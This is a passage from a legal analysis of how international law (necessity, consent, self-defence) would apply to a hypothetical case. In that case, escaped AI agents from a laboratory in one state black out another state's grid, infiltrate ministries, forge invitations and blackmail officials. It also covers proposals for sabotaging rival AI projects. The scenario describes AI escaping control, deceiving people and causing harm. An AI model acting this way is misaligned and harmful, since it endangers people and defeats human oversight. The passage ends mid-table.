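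The peril must be grave, imminent and established by evidence. In the Danube case, the Court accepted that a distant danger may count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. At stage 2, B does not need this broader reading of imminence, but it must show that the danger is continuing. If the agents have lost their access to the grid and the power is back, the deaths alone do not establish a new peril.

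The hardest condition for B to meet is that the intrusion must be the only way to avert the danger. A lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it is more costly or less convenient. B would have to explain why it could not disconnect the grid's control systems from the internet, run the hospitals on generators or get A's permission. The intrusion is also unnecessary if A is about to cut the power to the data centre.

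B must also avoid seriously impairing an essential interest of A or of the international community. Wiping one laboratory's machines would probably meet this test, but disabling the network that runs A's ambulances would not. B also cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger. Poor security at one hospital should not count as a substantial contribution, but it could count if B's intelligence service had broken into the laboratory and disabled its safeguards.

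If all these conditions hold, necessity could excuse a remote shutdown even though A is blameless. Lawyers disagree about whether necessity makes the act lawful or only removes responsibility for it, and B might still owe A compensation.

### The *Torrey Canyon*

In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and spilled large amounts of oil. After other measures had failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification, but stressed that the danger was extreme and that it had tried everything else first. No state protested. The ILC later used the episode to illustrate necessity.

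States then wrote rules for such cases. The *International Convention relating to Intervention on the High Seas in Cases of Oil Pollution Casualties* (1969) lets a coastal state take proportionate measures against a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution after an accident at sea. The state must first consult other states that the measures would affect, particularly the ship's flag state, unless the case is extremely urgent. It may not act against warships, and it must pay for any damage beyond what was reasonably necessary.

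This is a useful model for an AI treaty, but a poor precedent for bombing a data centre. The high seas belong to no state, so Britain did not enter anyone's territory, and Liberia's legal link to the wreck was that the ship flew its flag. A data centre in A is under A's exclusive authority, and people may work inside it or live nearby. The convention does not cover dangers on land, so it gives no state a right to bomb a burning refinery across the border. The *Torrey Canyon* therefore supports a remote shutdown by B better than it supports an air strike, even though Britain used bombs.

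Article 26 is a further obstacle to an air strike. Under it, neither necessity nor any other excuse in the ILC's articles can justify breaching a peremptory norm, a rule to which states accept no exceptions, such as the bans on genocide and aggression. Since two states cannot set such a norm aside by treaty, it would make little sense to let one state do so by declaring an emergency.

Lawyers disagree about whether the whole ban on force is peremptory or only the ban on aggression, the gravest form of force. On the narrower view, B might plead necessity to justify firing a single missile at an empty building. But Article 25 also excludes the plea where the obligation itself rules it out, and the Charter already provides for emergencies through its exceptions for self-defence and Security Council action. A general plea of necessity would let states avoid the limits on both exceptions.

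### Sabotage before an accident

Some strategists expect states to sabotage foreign AI projects much earlier. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. Their concern was superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities in nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state seemed about to use it to dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project, so each state would have reason not to try. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja describe the main red line as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. They want states to discuss such limits in advance and to escalate in steps.

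The critics doubt that the threat would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that AI progress is gradual and has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. A rival might hide its project, rebuild it after an attack, or retaliate. They point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which could deter China from sabotaging an American project.

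Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, so it does not require the secure retaliation that nuclear deterrence depends on. They add that a threat can deter without a precise red line, and that a recursion would probably take months or years, which leaves time to act. They attribute the danger of escalation to the race to superintelligence itself. This is the least satisfying part of their reply, because although a race may well be dangerous without their proposal, a state whose data centre has just failed still has to decide whether to strike back, and it may blame the wrong rival.

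The proposal has a weak basis in existing law. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war and that threatening sabotage is self-defence. The Lieber Institute's analysis finds it extremely unlikely that developing AI amounts to an imminent armed attack. It also finds that such research is usually not a prohibited intervention, which removes an obvious basis for countermeasures. It does conclude that carefully designed sabotage might break no rule, but that conclusion rests on the law on the use of force and non-intervention. On the strict view of sovereignty, hacking the project would itself be unlawful.

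The proposal is aimed at a rival's bid for dominance, not an accident. Hendrycks and Khoja mention that a recursion could lead to a loss of control, which would alarm even a state's allies. But the threat of sabotage is meant to influence the people who decide whether to run a dangerous project, so it comes too late once the agents have escaped. If such sabotage became common, it might even worsen B's position at stage 2, because A could mistake an emergency shutdown for an attempt to cripple its AI industry. B would therefore have good reason to tell A what it was doing.

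### Stages 1 and 2

At stage 1, B can secure its own networks, send A its evidence and use retorsion. A shutdown inside A would be lawful on the British view, unlawful on the African Union's and uncertain on the view in between. Countermeasures and necessity would probably not excuse it, because there has been no serious harm and no essential interest is in grave peril.

At stage 2, B should ask A to cut the power to the data centre and to answer within hours. If A can do it and refuses, B may take countermeasures. If A is willing but unable, B can plead necessity. If A does not answer, or B does not believe the answer, B could rely on both grounds in the alternative, though it would bear the risk of being wrong about the facts.

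The case is harder when A honestly says it needs six hours, because the agents' power line also supplies one of its hospitals, and B expects more of its own patients to die in that time. A may be acting diligently, and if so B cannot take countermeasures. B should still be able to plead necessity for switching off the agents alone, because A's plan, though an alternative to B's intrusion, does not protect the patients who would die waiting. If B can stop the agents only by cutting power to A's hospital as well, the plea probably fails.

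## Who can invite outside help when the government itself is disabled or compromised?

If A's government asks B to stop the agents, B does not have to show that A broke the law or that no other measure would have worked. But at stage 4 the agents are inside A's ministries, so B has to work out who is really asking and whether that person can speak for A.

### How consent works

Under Article 20 of the International Law Commission's (ILC) articles on state responsibility, an act does not wrong a state that validly consented to it, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. Lawyers disagree about why this works for the use of force, and Peters describes the main explanations in *Principle and Practice of Armed Intervention and Consent*. One is that invited force falls outside the ban on force altogether. Corten, in *Intervention by Invitation*, traces this reading to the wording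 of Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, and Britain relied on it in 2014 to explain its strikes on the Islamic State group in Iraq. Other lawyers think that invited force is still a breach and that consent only justifies or excuses it. Article 26 of the ILC articles, under which consent cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, is a problem for them if the ban is such a norm. The British reading avoids this problem and fits better with how states behave, since they routinely station troops on each other's territory without anyone calling it an excused breach.

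Consent is valid only if someone entitled to speak for the state gives it freely, before or during the act. If A approves a strike only afterwards, it gives up its claim against B, but the strike was still unlawful when B carried it out. The ILC's commentary adds that a state must actually express its consent, so B cannot rely on the assumption that A would have agreed if asked. Who can consent also depends on the act. For example, a police chief might be able to let B's engineers enter a building but not to authorize B's air force to bomb it.

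Even valid consent has limits. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, the International Court of Justice found that Congo had allowed Ugandan troops to act against rebels near their shared border. That consent did not cover Uganda's later advance deep into the country, and Congo could withdraw its consent without any particular formality.

The Institut de Droit International's *Military assistance on request* (2011), a resolution by a learned society of international lawyers, turns these principles into a procedure. The requesting state must make a new, valid and specific request for each case, even if a treaty already provides for assistance. The UN Secretary-General should receive notice of any request that leads to military assistance. The resolution is not binding, and it covers only sending armed forces during unrest short of civil war, so it does not cover a remote shutdown.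 It also does not settle which of two rival claimants may make the request.

### Who speaks for a state

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) presumes that a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can bind the state, and other governments normally treat requests for help in much the same way. Problems arise when people disagree about who holds those offices. The International Law Association's *Use of Force* (2022), an interim report by a committee of lawyers, treats it as uncontested that consent can provide a legal basis for military operations. But it warns of abuse and lists competing factions among the situations where consent may be problematic.

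Under the oldest test, effective control, the government is whoever actually governs most of the territory. Outsiders can apply this test without interpreting another country's constitution. *The modern practice of intervention by invitation in Africa* concludes that effective control, rather than democratic legitimacy, is still the starting point for identifying a government, and that incumbents, once recognized, have wide discretion to invite help. The test's drawback is that a government often needs help because it is losing control.

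Under a test of international recognition, the government is whoever other states treat as the government. Peters notes that a government can exist in law without recognition, but that lacking recognition seems to weaken its power to consent to force. Recognition can also outlast control. When Germany evacuated its citizens from Afghanistan in August 2021, it relied on the continuing consent of the government that the Taliban had just overthrown. That was convenient for Germany and illustrates the test's weakness, which is that states can recognize whoever will give them the answer they want.

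Some lawyers would instead require a democratic mandate, because they think only a government chosen by the people should be able to expose them to foreign troops. This requirement is attractive in principle but would prevent many existing governments from asking for help at all. Roth (2015), in *Whither Democratic Legitimism?*, agrees with Erika de Wet, a leading scholar of intervention by invitation, that customary law does not yet require democratic legitimacy for recognition.

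The tests often identify the same government. In *Military Intervention, Regional Organizations, and Host-State Consent*, Wippman considers consent a clear basis for intervention if it comes from a government that other states broadly recognize and that governs most of its territory. Invitations are disputed when they come from people who meet one test but fail another.

### Five invitations

In January 2013, Islamist armed groups that already held northern Mali began to advance south. Interim President Dioncounda Traoré asked France for help, and French forces intervened on 11 January. Traoré had no electoral mandate, because he had taken office after soldiers overthrew the elected president in 2012. His government had lost more than half of the country's territory, but it still held the capital and had recognition from other states. The intervention drew little objection, and *Under the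 UN Security Council's Watchful Eyes* (2013) calls the French and African operations "clearly legal".

Viktor Yanukovych, elected president of Ukraine in 2010, fled Kyiv in February 2014 after months of protests, and parliament voted to remove him. On 3 March, Russia's ambassador showed the Security Council a letter dated 1 March in which Yanukovych asked President Vladimir Putin to send troops. His claim to still be president had some basis, since the vote had fallen short of the majority the constitution required for impeachment. But by then he controlled nothing and was in Russia. Ukraine's constitution also required parliament to approve the entry of foreign troops, and Russian soldiers had seized key sites in Crimea before he signed the letter. Ukraine's new government and Western states rejected the invitation. On 27 March, 100 states in the UN General Assembly voted to affirm Ukraine's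 territorial integrity, with 11 against and 58 abstaining.

Yemen's president, Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi, was in little better a position on the ground a year later. The Houthis, a rebel movement, had taken the capital and put him under house arrest. He resigned in January 2015, escaped to Aden in February and withdrew his resignation. On 24 March, with Houthi forces closing in on Aden, he asked the Gulf states to intervene. He then left for Saudi Arabia, which led the bombing campaign that followed. His term had also arguably expired. Iran condemned the intervention, but most states still treated Hadi as president. In April the Security Council reaffirmed his legitimacy without authorizing or condemning the campaign.

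Adama Barrow won the Gambia's election in December 2016, but the incumbent, Yahya Jammeh, refused to leave. On 19 January 2017, Barrow was sworn in at the Gambian embassy in Senegal and appealed for help, though he had never controlled any Gambian territory. Troops from the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) crossed the border the same day, and Jammeh went into exile two days later. States mostly welcomed the result, and the Security Council had backed ECOWAS's efforts to install Barrow, "by political means first". Völkerrechtsblog argues that the intervention was nevertheless unlawful, because the Council had not authorized force and international law gives no right of invitation to a president in exile who has never been in effective control. Svicevic's *Military intervention in the Gambia* also considers whether ECOWAS could rely on consent the Gambia had given earlier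 by treaty.

Haiti's unelected acting prime minister, Ariel Henry, asked for an international armed force in October 2022, when gangs controlled much of the capital. President Jovenel Moïse had named him prime minister shortly before being assassinated in July 2021. The main foreign governments involved in Haiti recognized Henry, but many Haitians considered him illegitimate and opposed the request. No country was willing to lead a force on his invitation alone. The Security Council authorized a Kenyan-led mission a year later, with China and Russia abstaining. In March 2024, while Henry was abroad after signing an agreement in Nairobi, gangs attacked the airport and he could not return. He resigned, but the mission went ahead under a transitional council. With the transitional council's support, the Security Council voted in September 2025 to replace the mission with a larger Gang Suppression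 Force.

Effective control does not explain these reactions very well. Hadi and Barrow controlled little or nothing when they issued their invitations, yet most states accepted the invitations or at least did not object. Yanukovych had also once won an election, but few governments still treated him as president. In practice, broad recognition seems to make up for a loss of control, particularly when the Security Council or a regional organization confirms it. The Council often has an opportunity to do so. *Invitations to Intervene after the Cold War* (Fox, 2023) found that it passed resolutions on 76 per cent of internal conflicts between 1990 and 2013. However, it is risky to read too much into these cases, because silent states may like the outcome without accepting the legal argument. Völkerrechtsblog's objection to the Gambian intervention is a good one for that reason. Barrow's invitation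 would look much weaker if Jammeh's army had fought back.

### State A at stage 4

The agents' intrusion does not by itself end the authority of A's government. Rebels who drive out a government may eventually replace it, but the agents have not set up a rival government, and A's ministers remain in office even if they cannot use their own email. B should therefore look first to the people who held office before the attack and their constitutional successors for an invitation.

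Suppose A's prime minister has reached a provincial town and asks B for troops to seize the data centre. The defence minister, still in the capital, says the prime minister's messages are fake and tells B to stay out. Both may be honest. Effective control is a poor guide here because the agents can fake the evidence of it. If they send forged orders through the army's network, soldiers may appear to be following the prime minister or the defence minister when they are following the agents.

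If the prime minister is who she says she is, she has the better claim. The Vienna Convention presumes that she can speak for the state, and a defence minister normally cannot overrule her. But A's constitution might require parliament to approve foreign troops, as Ukraine's did. Breaching a domestic rule like this invalidates consent to a treaty only if the breach was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. B would be safest applying the same standard to the invitation and reading A's constitution before accepting.

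If B cannot tell which of the two officials in A has authority, it should not choose the one who wants what B wants. *Intervention and the Problematisation of Consent* describes a similar split in Venezuela in 2019. Juan Guaidó, whom many states recognized as president, asked the American military for help with "strategic planning", while the army stayed loyal to Nicolás Maduro and China, Russia, Turkey and Cuba still backed him. If American troops had entered at Guaidó's request, many states would have called it an invasion. B is in a somewhat better position because the two officials may agree on a limited form of help. If both would accept engineers cutting the power to the data centre, B can send the engineers while other states and A's institutions determine who may admit troops.

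Under this approach, an official whom the agents control could block a rescue by objecting to everything. But the alternative would let B enter whenever it could find one official in A to invite it, which would be easy to abuse.

B may also be unable to reach anyone in A's government. A's silence does not count as consent, even if every minister would have agreed. Consent can be implicit, though, if officials on the spot cooperate. In the *Savarkar* arbitration (1911), a French gendarme had helped British police recapture a prisoner who had swum ashore at Marseille, and the tribunal treated his help as France's implicit consent to the arrest. If A's police let B's engineers into the data centre and help them find the switches, B could make a similar argument. That argument would cover only what the police helped with, so it could not justify an air strike. B would need another legal ground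 for anything else, such as the plea of necessity for a remote shutdown.

### Forged, deceived and coerced invitations

B might receive a video call in which A's prime minister appears to ask, in her own voice, for a strike on a data centre. If the agents generated the call, A has not consented, and B would be acting on a sincere mistake. The danger is realistic, since in June 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted at least three foreign ministers. A government looking for an excuse to intervene could also forge an invitation itself.

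B's sincere belief that A had consented would probably not make the strike lawful. Under the ILC's commentary, it matters whether the acting state knew or ought to have known that the person who consented lacked authority, which suggests some protection for a state that trusts a real official. A forgery involves no official, and A should not lose its rights because a machine imitated its prime minister well. If the strike was unlawful, B would owe A reparation, though it might owe less if A's negligence had contributed to the damage, for example if A had left its official seals and passwords unprotected after learning of the intrusion.

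When a real official consents because of fraud, error or coercion, the ILC's commentary draws on the rules for treaties, which treat the three separately. Fraud under Article 49 of the Vienna Convention means deception by another negotiating state, so A can treat its consent as invalid if B obtained the invitation by giving it false intelligence. If the agents deceive A's minister, for instance by faking records of which data centre they are running in, A would have to rely on error under Article 48 instead. That article does not help a state that contributed to the mistake or had reason to suspect it. A knows that the agents are inside its ministries, so it might be unable to claim error if it trusted its own records.

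Coercion has more drastic effects. Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia, travelled to Berlin on 14 March 1939. Early the next morning, Hitler told him that German troops were about to invade, and Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha, who was old and ill, collapsed, and Hitler's doctor gave him injections. Hácha then signed a declaration that placed the Czech people under German protection. Some German troops had crossed the border before he signed.

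Hácha's signature would fail under two articles of the Vienna Convention. Article 51 deprives consent of legal effect if somebody obtained it through acts or threats against the state's representative. Article 52 makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. So if B tells A to admit its troops or face an unlawful air strike, A's agreement is void. Pressure from the emergency itself is not coercion; if it were, no state in serious trouble could validly accept help.

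Article 51 does not specify who must make the threats. If the agents find an official's medical records and threaten to publish them unless he invites B's troops, his consent has no legal effect, even though B did nothing wrong. Article 69 may still protect B. Acts that a state performs in good faith before anyone invokes a treaty's invalidity do not become unlawful just because the treaty is invalid, and only the party responsible for the coercion loses this protection. Applied to an invitation, this rule would cover what B's troops did before they learned of the blackmail. Once they knew, they would have to stop unless an official acting freely renewed the invitation.

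The agents could also trick or blackmail an official into refusing help. The law helps B much less in that case. B may not enter without a valid invitation, so setting aside an invalid refusal leaves it in the same position as setting aside an invalid invitation. If B believes that the agents are behind A's refusal, it still has to find someone in A with the authority to invite it in.

### Safeguards

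States could prevent many of these disputes by agreeing before an emergency on how to make and check a request for help. Some of the means already exist. Washington and Moscow have had a direct emergency link since 1963, and since 2024 the United Nations has run a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber incidents, which more than 100 states have joined. These channels help a government find the right office abroad, but they do not prove that the person who answers may invite foreign troops. Agents inside a ministry could also be reading its messages or replying to them.

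A secure channel should not depend on the ministry's ordinary network. Cryptographic signatures would help, as long as A keeps the keys on devices that the agents cannot reach. Older methods are harder for software to attack. Diplomatic couriers already have legal protection, and B's ambassador could visit the prime minister in person. A meeting would expose a synthetic voice, but it might not reveal that the prime minister was being blackmailed or deceived. The ambassador should therefore speak to her alone, away from any device, and bring B's own evidence so that the prime minister does not have to rely on A's records.

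Most constitutions say who takes over if a leader dies or cannot act, but foreign governments may not know whether that person can be reached or has the authority to invite troops. Under treaty law, a state can use a document called "full powers" to name someone to represent it for a particular purpose. A could put this old document to a new use by naming several deputies in advance and leaving signed copies at B's embassy. It could also require two of them to agree, so that the AI agents would gain nothing by blackmailing only one.

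The closest model for a request for help is the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency* (1986). Under it, a state that asks for help must specify the scope and type of assistance, normally directs that assistance on its own territory, and can end it by written notice. No equivalent exists for AI. The practice of giving public notice of invitations is partly established. Peters documents that France, Russia and the Gulf states each wrote to the United Nations about the requests they had received from Mali, Syria and Yemen.

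Expiry dates are already common. The Security Council, for example, limited its authorizations for Haiti to twelve months at a time. An AI emergency calls for much shorter periods. A could admit B's engineers to one named site for 72 hours, after which the permission would lapse unless a deputy renewed it in person. A can also withdraw its consent earlier, as the Institut de Droit International confirms, so the agents have a reason to forge a withdrawal while B's engineers are at work. A should therefore specify in its original request how it will authenticate a withdrawal. B would still have to honor a genuine withdrawal that arrived by another route, so it should pause anything irreversible while it checks a doubtful message.

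## Can an AI that nobody ordered to attack trigger the right of self-defence?

Self-defence is the only ground on which B could bomb the data centre without A's consent or the Security Council's permission. Article 51 of the Charter allows it "if an armed attack occurs", but does not define an armed attack. B would have little trouble showing that the harm at stage 2 was grave enough. But nobody intended that harm, and lawyers disagree about whether an armed attack has to be intentional and whether it needs an attacker that international law recognizes.

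### How much harm is enough

The usual test comes from the Nicaragua judgment. The ICJ held that when a state sends armed bands across a border, the operation is an armed attack if its "scale and effects" would have made it one, rather than a mere frontier incident, had regular troops carried it out. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force, but most states have not adopted its view.

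The Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the same test to cyber operations. An operation is an armed attack if it kills or seriously injures a number of people or does significant damage to property. Spying, stealing data and briefly interrupting non-essential services do not qualify. Indirect harm counts if it was reasonably foreseeable, such as illness from drinking water after hackers disable a purification plant. Deaths in a hospital without electricity are at least as easy to foresee, so B can count its forty patients even though the agents only interfered with the power supply. Forty hospital deaths would be more than a frontier incident if a foreign air force had caused them, so they are serious enough to meet the test here too.

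Stage 1 is well below the threshold because the agents did no damage, and it is probably not even a use of force. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (Buchan, 2026) concludes from state practice that placing software capable of an attack in another state's networks is not a use of force, however large the intrusion, though it may be an unlawful threat of force.

### The "specific intention" in *Oil Platforms*

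During the Iran-Iraq war, the American navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf, first in 1987 after a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, an American-flagged tanker, and again in 1988 after a mine damaged an American warship. The United States claimed self-defence, but the ICJ rejected the claim in *Oil Platforms* (2003), mainly because the evidence did not prove that Iran was responsible. The Court also considered whether the incidents would have been an armed attack on the United States if Iran had been behind them. It noted that the missile, allegedly fired from more than 100 kilometres away, could not have been aimed at the *Sea Isle City* in particular. It also noted that the United States had not shown that a mine struck by another tanker was laid "with the specific intention of harming that ship" or other American vessels.

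On a broad reading, this would defeat B's claim even if A's own army had been running the agents. The Nicaragua judgment offers some support for that reading. The Court found it hard to classify Nicaraguan incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica, partly because it had little information about the possible motivations behind them.

The narrower reading of *Oil Platforms* is more convincing. The Court was asking whether the United States, rather than shipping in general, had been the target, and whoever lays a mine intends to sink a ship. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether a pure accident can be an armed attack. It also accepted that the mining of a single warship might be enough to trigger the right of self-defence, and did not mention motive in that passage. William Taft, then the State Department's legal adviser, wrote in 2004 that international law has no requirement of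 specific intention.

The Tallinn Manual's experts disagreed about a case closer to stage 2, in which one state's cyber espionage unexpectedly causes serious damage to another state's critical infrastructure. Some would not call that an armed attack. The majority thought that only scale and effects matter, but warned that the victim might find it hard to show that a forcible response was necessary. National criminal laws often similarly allow people to defend themselves against an attacker who is insane or has made an honest mistake.

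### Buchan's case against requiring intent

Buchan makes the most detailed argument that intent is irrelevant, although he writes about the ban on force in Article 2(4), not the right of self-defence in Article 51, and about AI systems that states themselves deploy. He first distinguishes three meanings of intent. If the law requires specific intent, a state breaches the ban only when it hits the target it meant to hit. If the law requires hostile intent, a state that bombs the wrong building in the country it meant to attack breaches the ban, but one that bombs a neighbouring country by mistake does not. If general intent is enough, a state that meant to use force anywhere is responsible wherever the force lands, but not when a malfunction launches a missile that nobody meant to fire.

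The few scholars who have considered the question mostly favour requiring hostile intent, but Buchan finds their reasons weak. They note that the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, a forerunner of Article 2(4), outlawed war as an instrument of national policy, which implies a deliberate act. Buchan answers that the Charter bans force, a wider category than war. They also argue that using force is a form of intervention, and that intervention requires deliberate coercion. Buchan thinks the rules on force and intervention have diverged, and that the ban on force is now about violence. He also rejects the argument that a use of force must be intentional because a threat of force must be.

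Their best evidence is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia. The pilots were using outdated maps. China protested that the bombing violated its sovereignty and the law on diplomatic relations, but it did not mention Article 2(4), the UN Charter's ban on force. This suggests that China did not consider a mistaken attack a prohibited use of force. Buchan found that, in the Security Council debate, China called the bombing unlawful "whether deliberate or not", while Russia and Iraq said that it violated the Charter. He infers that these states held the United States responsible without regard to fault. That is possible, but angry speeches are uncertain evidence of a legal position, and he concedes that none of the three cited Article 2(4).

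His argument has better support in the statements that states have published on cyber operations. None of those he reviewed makes intention or negligence a condition of breaching Article 2(4). Australia and New Zealand consider effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union also refers to expected effects. The United States has listed intent as a factor, but not a requirement.

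Buchan does not require fault, but limits a state's responsibility for what its machines do by requiring causation, which has two parts. First, it must be true that the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct, which is easy to show when the state has deployed an AI system. Second, the harm must be something a reasonable state in the same position would have expected.

A state whose surveillance drone crashes in a storm has used force if the storm was forecast, but not if it was a freak storm. If a state plants malware in a foreign nuclear plant and a technician there accidentally releases it onto the internet, the state is responsible for the damage elsewhere, because such programs are known to escape. Like Marques, he would hold a state responsible for what an inadequately tested system does and for any outside interference that the state should have foreseen.

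Buchan also considers software that a state has programmed only to copy data, but which starts deleting data or shutting down networks because it has learned that this serves its goal. He argues that a state should not deploy a system unless it is reasonably confident about what the system will do, and should bear responsibility if it deploys one anyway. He doubted that the technology could yet behave this way. The agent behind the Medicare breach did less damage, but it too had gone beyond its task.

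This is a sensible way to allocate responsibility, but it would help B only if A's government had deployed the agents, because Article 2(4) binds states. Buchan leaves aside the dispute over whether it also binds private actors. Even if A's government had deployed them, an unintended breach of Article 2(4) might not count as an armed attack under Article 51. Since an armed attack is a grave use of force, it would be odd to require intent for it but not for a lesser use of force. But intent may matter more for an armed attack because the victim can respond with force, not just claim reparation as it could after an accidental breach of Article 2(4).

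The best answer to that concern is the separate requirement that self-defence be necessary. When an accident is over, the victim has nothing left to repel, so it may demand compensation but not use force. Intent can then help show whether more attacks are coming without being part of the definition.

### The missile that landed in Pakistan

An accident between two hostile states shows how a victim may respond. On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian missile crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. It landed about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan and damaged a wall in a residential area, with no reported casualties, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). This was almost certainly the first time one nuclear-armed state had accidentally launched a missile at another, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*. India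 acknowledged the launch two days later, blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable". In August it dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures.

In its first protest, Pakistan accused India of violating its airspace, endangering civilian flights and acting with "negligence" (Pakistan's Press Information Department, *Pakistan registers strong protest over unprovoked violation of its airspace*, 2022). It demanded an investigation but did not mention an armed attack or self-defence. The foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, then wrote to the Security Council asking for a joint inquiry (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan urges UNSC to press India on holding joint-probe on missile fiasco*, 2022). He also asked why India had not warned Pakistan immediately, and whether India's armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling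 the missile. He referred to self-defence only in general terms, as something Pakistan was determined and able to exercise under the Charter.

Pakistan has used much stronger language about deliberate acts. In 2019, after Indian aircraft crossed the line that divides Kashmir, Qureshi reserved the right to respond in self-defence, as Dawn reported. When India struck several places in Pakistan in May 2025, Pakistan's ambassador to the United Nations accused India of aggression and expressly invoked Article 51 in his *Letter dated 6 May 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Pakistan* (2025).

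Pakistan's response does not show that it regards intent as essential to an armed attack. A damaged wall falls short of an armed attack on almost any view, and the missile had already crashed when Pakistan had to decide what to do. Pakistan also had good reason not to escalate against a nuclear-armed neighbour. A year after the accident, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Pakistan reiterates its concern on India’s irresponsible firing of BrahMos supersonic missile* (2023) described the launch as a violation of the UN Charter and of the rules on state responsibility. That is consistent with Buchan's view that a state can breach the ban on force by accident, although Pakistan may have had other parts of the Charter in mind.

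The agents at stage 2 may cut the power again, whereas the missile's flight over Pakistan lasted about seven minutes and could not resume. This difference favours B, and the laboratory's assurance that it never meant any harm does nothing to prevent another power cut.

### AI that fights back by mistake

States may also authorise AI systems to respond to attacks, and these systems may wrongly detect an attack. Suppose A's army runs automated cyber defences that misclassify routine traffic from B as an intrusion and shut down B's grid. A did intend the system to use force, but only in self-defence.

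A strict reading of Article 51 allows self-defence only against a real armed attack, so any such error is a breach. The main precedent for excusing mistakes is from July 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had taken for a fighter jet, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for a mistake about the facts, and several states, including Britain, France and Japan, seemed to agree. Iran maintained that the shooting would have been unlawful even if it had been a mistake. Marko Milanovic, who has written extensively on this question, tentatively accepts an excuse for honest and objectively reasonable mistakes in on-the-spot reactions. The Tallinn Manual likewise judges a state's decision by the information available when it acted.

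Applying that standard to an autonomous system is awkward, because no official assesses the facts when the system responds. Whether A acted reasonably would instead depend on what it did beforehand. A careful state would train the system on enough good data, test it in realistic conditions and against other autonomous systems, and hire friendly hackers to attack it. Some lawyers would require all these checks, even if they go beyond what an ordinary reasonable state does today, because a wrong decision to use force can start a war. It also seems fair to make the state that deployed the system prove that its error was reasonable, since only that state has the test records.

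This approach can lead to a different result from Buchan's. Under a standard of reasonable care, A is excused if it did everything it reasonably could to prevent the error. For Buchan, careful preparation does not excuse A if a reasonable state would still have expected the harm.

Even if A is excused, B should not have to endure the attack. A's precautions affect whether it owes compensation, but B's patients need electricity whether or not A was careful. B must meet the same standard, so if its automated defences identify A as the attacker and strike back, B will have to show that it had good reason to trust them.

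### Who is the attacker?

At stage 2 the agents belong to a private laboratory, so B must also identify someone or something capable of an armed attack. The laboratory's conduct is not legally attributable to A, the origin state and the obvious candidate. At most, A supervised the laboratory badly. In the Nicaragua case, the court held that even supplying rebels with weapons was not an armed attack, and negligent regulation is much further from one.

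B might argue instead that a non-state actor attacked it. The ICJ has been reluctant to accept such claims. In its 2004 advisory opinion *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall in the Occupied Palestinian Territory*, the Court described Article 51 as recognizing self-defence against an armed attack "by one State against another State". Israel had not claimed that a foreign state was behind the attacks on it, and the threat came from territory that Israel controlled, so the Court found Article 51 irrelevant. Several judges objected that the article does not say who must carry out the attack.

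A year later, in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, the Court rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence against Congo because the rebel attacks on Uganda were not attributable to Congo. It expressly left open whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Judge Pieter Kooijmans would have held that it may, since he thought it unreasonable to deny a state the right of self-defence merely because no state had attacked it.

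State practice has moved in his direction since al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001. The next day, the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence in a resolution that named no state as the attacker, and NATO invoked its collective defence clause for the first time. This episode does not settle the question, because when the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October, it told the Council that the Taliban government had supported al-Qaeda. The strikes on the Islamic State group in Syria from 2014 are clearer evidence, because the United States, Britain, France and others claimed self-defence without alleging that Syria was responsible for the group's attacks. Many of the states that accept such claims also rely on the contested unable-or-unwilling doctrine to explain why they may enter the host state's territory. Some states, including Mexico and Brazil, have resisted this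 expansion of self-defence.

Even if non-state groups can commit armed attacks, the laboratory is a poor fit, because its staff attacked nobody and are trying to end the blackout. The remaining candidates are the agents themselves, which have no legal personality, meaning that international law gives them no rights or duties of their own. That is a weak objection on its own, because al-Qaeda was not a legal person either. The more important difference is that al-Qaeda consisted of people who had chosen violence and whom the law could punish. The Tallinn Manual's experts could not agree on whether one person acting alone can commit an armed attack, and they did not consider attacks by a group that includes no people.

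Stage 2 could therefore be treated in law as a disaster with no attacker, like a flood that crosses the border after a dam bursts. B could then plead necessity for a remote shutdown, but it could not claim self-defence. Unlike a flood, however, the agents can choose targets and find ways around defences, which makes them more like an enemy to the people trying to stop them. Article 51 is also broad enough to cover them, since it requires only that an armed attack occur. Still, no court has accepted an armed attack without a human attacker, and no state appears to have claimed one.

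### Where the readings diverge

All the main readings lead to the same answer for stage 1. They lead to different answers for stage 2, and would also do so if A's army, rather than a private laboratory, had been running the agents.

| What counts as an armed attack | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 2, if A's army ran the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave force that a state intended | No | No | No |
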